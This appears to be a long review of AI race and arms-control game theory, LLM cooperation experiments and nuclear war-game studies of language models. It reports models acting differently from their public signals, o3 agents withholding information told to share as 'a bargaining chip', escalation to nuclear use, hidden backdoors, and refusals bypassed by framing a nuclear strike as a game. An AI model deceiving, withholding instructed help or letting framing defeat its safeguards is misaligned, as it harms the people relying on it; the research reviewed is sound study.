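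Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race among three AI companies, each of which gets the whole benefit of arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The model takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them. It is better evidence on which policies help. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54%, and one company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

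### Should a country race?

The case for racing is strongest for a government that expects someone else to race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument before rejecting it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that a rival is racing or will race. Some also argue that slower development would slow safety research, because researchers need to study the most advanced systems.

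On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race between two countries is worth less than 2 because it raises the risk of misuse, war and loss of control. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Many of the necessary precautions are also political, and laws and treaties are hard to speed up. Even if an evaluation finds a system too dangerous, the finding is of little use to a country that cannot stop without losing to its rival.

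These dangers do not necessarily remove the incentive to race. Even if the payoff from mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, each country still does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Opponents of racing must also show that racing while the rival holds back is worse for a country than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think it is. First, a country may need a very large lead to dominate others, and rivals could shrink that lead by stealing the AI model or sabotaging data centres. Second, the leader risks losing control of its own system.

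If these reasons lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, the race would become a stag hunt. A country would then do better to hold back if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American efforts to win could provoke it to start. Their concern is reasonable, but intentions can change faster than a country that held back can catch up, and supporters of racing need only believe that China is likely to race later.

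A country might also start a war to stop a rival from winning. This is Fearon's case of the growing state, except that the growth would take only a few years. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and find that it would be hard to make such a promise believable. A penalty that would deter the United States today might no longer do so once AI had made it far more powerful, and a later president might not share the current one's intentions.

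Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, because a rival may doubt that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would abuse its power. Suppose a rival government puts the chance of each at one-half, assuming the earlier ones come true. It then sees a one-in-eight chance of disaster. If American promises halve its estimate of the chance of abuse, the chance of disaster falls to one in sixteen, which may be too low to justify a war.

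### What companies and governments have agreed

The most recent American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary and covers only companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Audits may lead companies to take more care, but in Gan's model they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

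Governments have agreed on less. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limits the development of AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control of such decisions, since a weaker state that was falling behind might find automation attractive. Donald Trump has meanwhile presented AI as a contest that the United States must win.

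Proposals to verify limits on AI usually start with computing power, because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could measure what an AI system can do. But as Gan points out, companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research, so a count would not show whether a company had broken a limit on training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how governments could monitor known computing power well enough to enforce a halt.

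Inspectors who could see everything the chips were doing might learn commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that could prove how a developer trained a model while protecting private information. These methods would resemble the sensor used under the INF Treaty, which identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Researchers still have to develop tools for AI that work in practice.

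### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The AI race is politically similar to the nuclear arms race. Each side may see the other's precautions as threats, neither can bind its future leaders, and a temporary lead may tempt one side to attack. The detection formula for arms treaties also applies. If a government thinks secret AI development would let it dominate its rivals, the gain from cheating may be so large that even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

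Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could both believe they were ahead. Someone who steals an AI model can also make more copies of it, unlike someone who steals a missile. Private companies lead AI development and earn money from it, so limiting AI has a commercial cost that limiting warheads does not.

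*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a consultant's working paper, compares AI with cases of successful arms control on eight counts and finds AI harder to limit on all of them. The paper goes too far in treating AI as an easy field to enter and limits on it as impossible to verify. Only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and they depend on large data centres that are hard to hide. A limit on the biggest projects might therefore be verifiable even if a limit on all AI research would not be.

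AI may be easier to limit than warheads in one respect, because an AI system that escapes control also endangers the country that built it, while a hidden warhead mainly endangers the other side. If two rival governments both believed this danger was large, each might want to hold back as long as the other did, and inspections could assure each that the other was holding back. If one government thought the danger was small, it would still see a prisoner's dilemma and would race regardless of what its rival promised.

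## Do more capable AI systems cooperate better?

The race to build AI and the rivalries between states that use it might become less dangerous if AI systems turned out to be very good at cooperating. Allan Dafoe calls an extreme version of this hope the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he described it as the idea that AI systems' skill at cooperating will grow along with their general ability, until AGIs cooperate well enough to solve global coordination problems.

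If the hypothesis is true, developers only need to make AGI safe and aligned, and AGI will handle cooperation. Separate research on cooperation would then add little, and the last of the six earlier premises would be false.

Dafoe doubts the hypothesis, but he expects almost any kind of AI development to produce some cooperative skill as a by-product. This is a softer position than the 2021 *Nature* commentary took. He now defends early research on cooperation in the same way as early research on alignment. Both would make some progress anyway, but it is safer if that progress comes before the most powerful systems do. Timing also matters because the hypothesis is about AGI, and the dangerous race described in the previous section would happen before anyone had built AGI.

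### Could machines bargain better than people?

Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, which is one reason to expect AI systems to cooperate. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that an agent that cannot work with others is bad at its job, so companies have a commercial reason to fix this. AI agents can also exchange far more words than human negotiators would have the patience for. Because software can be copied, a developer can test a model on thousands of past disputes and show that an exact copy will handle the next one the same way.

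Dafoe suggests that two rivals could also seal their AI delegates in a "box" that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that they found none. This could help with the secret weapon in Fearon's bargaining problem. If A's delegate learned about the weapon inside the box, it would see that A could expect only 35 − 10 = 25 from a war, not 50, and that both sides would do better with any deal giving B between 55 and 75 than with war. But B's delegate would still have to prove that the weapon exists.

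In the most ambitious proposal, which Dafoe credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, two AI systems would jointly build a third, each checking that it had no hidden bias towards the other side, and then hand over decisions to it. Dafoe finds this the most compelling account of how AI could solve commitment problems, but says nobody should count on it.

Dafoe's first reason for doubt is that AI systems might be harder to understand than people. People share a biology and much of their culture, they want broadly similar things, and a democracy's rivals can read its newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals. Most people would refuse to bet a whole company on even odds of doubling its value or losing everything, but an AI system might value every dollar equally and accept slightly better odds. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 in a costless fight.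 A cautious person might settle for 40, but an agent that values every unit equally would reject anything below 50. A negotiator who mistook that agent for a cautious person and offered 45 would start a fight.

Researchers might learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, but a bargainer has little reason to let its opponent do this. Even full access might not be enough, because a developer can give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave quite differently when given a particular input. Wiblin noted that such triggers are extremely hard to detect with current methods. Dafoe added that a subtle one could reverse the meaning of everything the other side had read. Shulman's jointly built AI would therefore work only if both sides could rule out backdoors in it, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the problems that make AI systems hard to trust.

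### Disposition and skill

Wiblin also asked whether today's chatbots are already very cooperative. Dafoe replied that a cooperative disposition is different from cooperative skill. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to help others or do what is best for the group. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and keep arrangements that leave everyone involved better off, even when the others are selfish. Chatbots mostly deal with one user at a time, so their behavior shows little about this skill. Dafoe also expects niceness to matter less once AI agents bargain for people, because each owner will want an agent that represents them faithfully rather than one that is generous to others.

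Refusing to cooperate can therefore be a success in one experiment and a failure in another. An agent told to maximise its own points should defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and doing so shows that it has understood the game. If the game will probably continue for many rounds with a partner that returns cooperation, defecting loses points and suggests a lack of skill. If an agent is told to maximise the group's total but refuses to give help when it would lose nothing by helping, it has failed to follow its instructions.

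### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Much of the worry that capability harms cooperation comes from an experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with the same multiplier as the earlier example (1.6). Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and in a full group of seven it got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Each round, agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

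| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models. Free-riding earned o1-mini's agents an average of 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 46.8 for Llama's agents and 40 if nobody had contributed. But the instructions gave the agents no goal, so it is hard to say whether the reasoning models lacked skill or took the task to be about their own earnings. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run.

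Later studies cast some doubt on the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games and found that reasoning versions were not reliably more selfish than the others. Another large comparison found that by 2026, recent models without step-by-step reasoning were also defecting.

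### Which mechanisms restored cooperation?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of skill, because it told every model to maximise its own points and then changed the rules so that cooperating could earn more points. It used four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it takes $2 from the other. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a player who drops to $4 gets $6. The same incentive to undercut applies at each lower price until both players name $2.

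The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from May 2024. When they played once with no extra rules, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, which is the correct choice for an agent that wants only its own points. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually free-rode.

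Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism:

- With repetition, the same players met again after each round with a probability of 80%.
- With reputation, each player met new partners every round and could see what they had done recently.
- With a mediator, players could hand their decision to a third party that followed a published plan.
- With a contract, players agreed in advance on payments that depended on what each of them did.

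In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player earns 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If players punish a defection forever, a defector gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, and there are four later rounds on average. A mediator can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than refusing. If the other player delegates too, it earns 2, while refusing earns at most 1. It also protects a player against a defector. A contract works if anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator more than 1. With a payment of 1.5, cooperating against a cooperator earns 2, while defecting earns 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns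 1.5 and defecting earns 1.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after better-scoring models have gradually replaced the others, as might happen if users switched to more successful agents.

| Mechanism | Mixed group of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
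| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of partners' partners too | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with only partners' own records | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually recognised and accepted it. Most of their explanations for cooperating referred to self-interest, so the models had at least partly understood why cooperation was in their interest under the new rules.

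Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the first round with new partners, before anyone had a record, every model except the two Gemini versions defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and they defected at least 80% of the time against partners who had just defected. More detailed records seemed to reduce cooperation slightly, though the difference is within the margin of error. They should have helped, since they show whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish another player's defection.

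Other models have behaved differently with strangers. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner but 29% with changing partners, while most of the language models cooperated about as much with changing partners, or more. One version of Qwen cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner. This probably reflects a disposition to cooperate rather than skill at it, because an agent that cooperates with everybody is easy to exploit.

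*CoopEval* also contains the best evidence that newer models are more skilled. GPT-4o was more generous than GPT-5.2 when nothing rewarded generosity, but it did much worse when cooperation was rewarded, achieving 24% of the possible gain with a mediator and 45% with contracts, compared with 76% and 83% for GPT-5.2. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice, then picked at random to stay unpredictable. Newer models are not reliably better at everything, though. In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is stable without any mechanism, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better outcome.

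### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without a conflict between individual and group interests. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and had to complete tasks that each needed four pieces. An agent could ask others for the pieces it lacked, and the sender lost nothing by sharing because it kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. An agent's own score came only from the tasks it completed, so sharing did not affect it.

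Perfectly cooperating agents would have completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, and those running Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Despite the paper's title, there was no clear relationship between capability and cooperation across the eight models (the correlation was 0.16). With so few models, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

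Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. o3's agents reached 95% of the maximum when software answered every request, so they could do the work, but they reached 15% when software made the requests and they only had to answer them. o3's private notes also suggest unwillingness. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage.

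The test of willingness has a flaw, however. o3-mini's agents scored 17% when software made the requests and 50% when they made their own, even though they had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. Automatic requests should only have made the task easier. Perhaps the flood of messages overwhelmed the agents or made them suspicious. If so, a low score does not measure unwillingness alone. The evidence that o3 was unwilling to cooperate is stronger because its notes also support that conclusion.

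Small changes to the rules increased output substantially. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of what a completed task earned, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100. Explicit instructions to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A company that owns all ten agents could easily make these changes, but if rivals owned the agents, somebody would have to pay the bonus and check that the information was true.

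### Long memories and fixed habits

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a good record of the past often made AI agents cooperate less. Theorists usually expect such a record to help, because players can reward those who cooperated and punish those who did not. Copies of seven models played four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The agents were told to aim for long-term rewards and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

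With no memory the agents mostly defected, and a few rounds of memory usually led them to cooperate. Beyond that, longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with two past rounds in memory, but in only 21% with 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in that game, but its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 75% to 4% as its memory grew.

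Memories of past defections seem to be the cause. When the experimenters kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with an invented history of mutual cooperation, agents in the trust game cooperated much more. Agents often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before deciding, perhaps because this gave them more room to list past defections. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision and in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first.

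Liu and colleagues also retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of long-term reasoning, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose in all four games, including from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They present this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the training may have taught the model to always cooperate. A skilled agent would also stop cooperating with a partner that kept cheating, and whether the retrained model would do so cannot be tested in games between cooperative copies of itself.

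In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models respond to their situation. They used the climate game of Milinski and colleagues, in which players risk losing what they have left if the group misses a target. Human groups had succeeded more often when that risk was higher. Each of the six players started with 40 units, and a fair share of the target was 20. The researchers ran 3,950 games, including some at every level of risk from zero to certainty.

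| Model | Average contribution when there is no risk | Games that reached the target | Average kept per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The last two columns are averages over all risk levels, and the best possible play would have kept 25.5. Four of the five models paid roughly a fair share or more even when there was no risk and paying helped nobody. Grok's groups always avoided disaster but gave away nearly everything to do so. Qwen's agents paid steadily for nine rounds and then usually skipped the tenth, so the group narrowly missed the target.

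Three of the models could identify the strategy with the higher payoff at each level of risk when asked separately, yet they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Extreme caution could explain contributing at a low risk, but not at zero risk. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered eliminated most of the pointless contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at a 10% risk (7.7 units) and a fair share at 90% (20.1 units).

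Such habits can work well among copies of one model but fail when different models play together. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their fair share, which left nothing to cover one player's missing payment. Selection, in which agents copied whichever model earned more, did not fix this in a population of six. Qwen did best by contributing least, and at a 90% risk the group reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In *CoopEval*, selection made agents more cooperative because the paper's mechanisms made free-riding unprofitable.

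People vary their behaviour more than many models do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either never cooperated or cooperated far more often than the 20–50% rate that prisoner's dilemma studies report for people.

### Does capability help?

Capability has a small effect on cooperation where researchers have measured it across many models. Kumar and colleagues scored each model's play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, purely selfish play. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.06. Their largest model was a little over a hundred times the size of the smallest, which implies a difference of about 0.1. The choice of game mattered much more. Models came close to the best outcome in 64% of games where the group's result depended on the member who made the least effort, but in only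 0.5% of games about sharing a limited resource.

Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. In the same analysis, scores on a mathematics test did not predict cooperation. All 41 models had 70 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so none was close to the most capable systems.

Most of these results are also old by AI standards. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* used models from 2025, and the newest models in *CoopEval* date from late 2025. Huynh and colleagues tested more recent models, but chose ones that a company might use to run many agents at once. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Reasoning models stood out as free-riders in early 2025 but no longer did a year later, so we can infer little about AGI from a trend across these models.

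The evidence counts against relying on the hypothesis that more capable AI systems cooperate better. Newer models seem better at using a well-designed mechanism, but capable models have withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, kept retaliating for past defections and ignored how much was at stake. Dafoe's worries about alien goals and backdoors remain almost untested, because most of these games pair models with copies of themselves or with others that have the same simple goal.

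### From small games to treaties

Contracts and mediators worked best in *CoopEval*, but the software carried out every contract automatically, and governments have no authority above them that could do the same. Repeated play is closer to the situation of states because it needs no enforcer, and it recovered 59% of the possible gain in mixed groups. Selection raised this to 99%, but only by removing the less successful players, and a nuclear power can't be removed for negotiating badly.

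The failure to cooperate with changing partners probably matters more for markets full of AI agents than for treaties, because the same three states dominate nuclear arms control year after year, even if their leaders change. The weakness with long memories may matter more for treaties, since a government would naturally give an AI adviser the whole record of a rival's violations.

The games also leave out much of what makes treaties hard. Players know the payoffs and see every move, whereas inspectors may catch only a fraction of cheating. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that games can predict behaviour elsewhere, as models which cooperated well in games also produced better scientific reports when they worked in teams with a shared budget. But those teams had a common goal, which rival governments lack.

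A government can therefore learn more from a bad result in such a game than from a good one. An agent that cannot sustain cooperation with its own copy, when both can see every move and expect to meet a hundred more times, is unlikely to sustain it for two states that distrust each other. Success is weaker evidence that an agent could do so, because the game is the easiest version of the test.

Most of these games also have only one obvious way to cooperate, but governments have to choose among many possible deals that favour different sides. The contracts in *CoopEval* provide a limited example of this problem. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude earned 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. A government whose AI negotiator did as badly as Claude would have good reason to reject the deal, even if it made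 both countries better off.

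## How do AI systems act in simulated nuclear decisions?

Since 2024, researchers have used war games to study what language models do when they lead or advise a nuclear-armed state. Unlike the dilemmas in the last section, these games include threats, alliances, the fear of a surprise attack and other things that make a nuclear crisis dangerous.

### Early war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in war games among invented countries. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first as reasons for their actions.

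The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, could change a model's decision. The comparison with experts is still valuable because the nuclear studies of 2026 had no human players.

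### Payne's 21 crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The two states had invented names but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. To imitate accidents, the computer gave each action at the nuclear level a 5–15% chance of becoming up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

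In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened the enemy's cities.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it crossed the nuclear-use threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Turns in which its action matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
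| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because two of the actions above the threshold are threats to destroy cities rather than attacks. A game also counted if it included just one such action in up to 40 turns. A critical LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model crossed the threshold in at most 11% of its actions. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for something milder, the share of games in which both sides at least hinted at nuclear weapons.

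Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule turned into all-out war. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action more extreme, and that these two games ended before GPT-5.2 could respond to the accident. Jacobs's news article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* misleadingly described the random accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, as choices that went beyond the models' own reasoning.

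Claude never reached all-out war, but luck may have played a part. In ten cases it went as far as threatening cities, two steps below all-out war. If each of those threats had carried a 10% risk of accidental escalation, equally likely to be one, two or three steps, Claude would have had about an even chance of avoiding all-out war in all ten cases.

### Signals, threats and deadlines

Payne also reports frequent deception. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its milder turns, but usually went further than announced when it chose more extreme nuclear actions. Gemini was unpredictable at every level. However, some mismatches were toward restraint. GPT-5.2 did less than it had announced in 15% of turns and more in 10%.

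It is also unclear how much a false signal could mislead a rival. Payne describes signals in one part of the appendix as a way to communicate within a turn, but writes in another that a model saw its rival's signal only on the following turn. If signals arrived a turn late, a model could use them to build a reputation, but not to hide the move it was about to make.

Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"), and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. More believable threats did not necessarily work better. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side usually found the other credible, but the game still ended in a decisive victory after seven turns of rapid escalation. This was only one game, but it is consistent with Clifton's warning that better commitment can make conflict worse.

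Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a nuclear strike, reasoning that it would otherwise certainly lose, and it won. Such a strike carried little risk because the game ended at the deadline and nobody could retaliate, whereas a real government would have to deal with the consequences.

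The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways. In one, leaders were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy finished preparing its own attack, and the only deliberate all-out war happened in that scenario. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

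Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Their most conciliatory choice was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

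### What the rules rewarded

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory and brought nothing in return. The scenarios also included warnings that losing or backing down would ruin the leaders' alliances, standing or hold on power.

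According to the appendix, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, although Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players could gain almost nothing jointly except by avoiding mutual destruction. The results are therefore evidence of how these models compete under such rules, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could find a bargain that both sides preferred to war. Still, the rules did not make nuclear use inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a test of alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

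*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, supports the idea that objectives matter. In the study, AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war but made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

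League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and caution that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Both explanations could be right. Training texts alone would not explain why the players found peaceful ways out until Red received a goal, but they may influence what a model does once it has a goal it can't easily reach peacefully.

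Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models produce data about the models rather than about how people behave in a crisis. This is a serious objection to using AI players in place of officers and diplomats. It matters less for AI safety research, which studies how the models behave, but a model may still act differently in a game than when an official asks it for advice.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Only one of the game's two invented countries had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the other country and won the game. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes may therefore offer little protection if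 a user can get around it by calling the decision a game. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Real states and repeated questions

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, avoided some of these problems by asking separate questions with no winner. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

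In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In the arms control scenarios, it could only cooperate with an agreement or decline.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agreed (escalation) | Declined arms control | All five runs agreed (arms control) |
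|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 54% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% | 77% |

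A model that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40% of the time. All eight models chose one less often than that, and almost all their nuclear answers were threats.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games rather than single answers and includes some threats. Earlier losses also carried over into later decisions in Payne's games, while each benchmark question started afresh.

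The newer studies confirm the 2024 findings that language models can escalate and that their choices are hard to predict. They also weaken the case that escalation is a general tendency of language models, since the same model can be restrained in one test and aggressive in another. Nuclear use was rare in Rivera and colleagues' games, common in Payne's and nearly absent from the benchmark.

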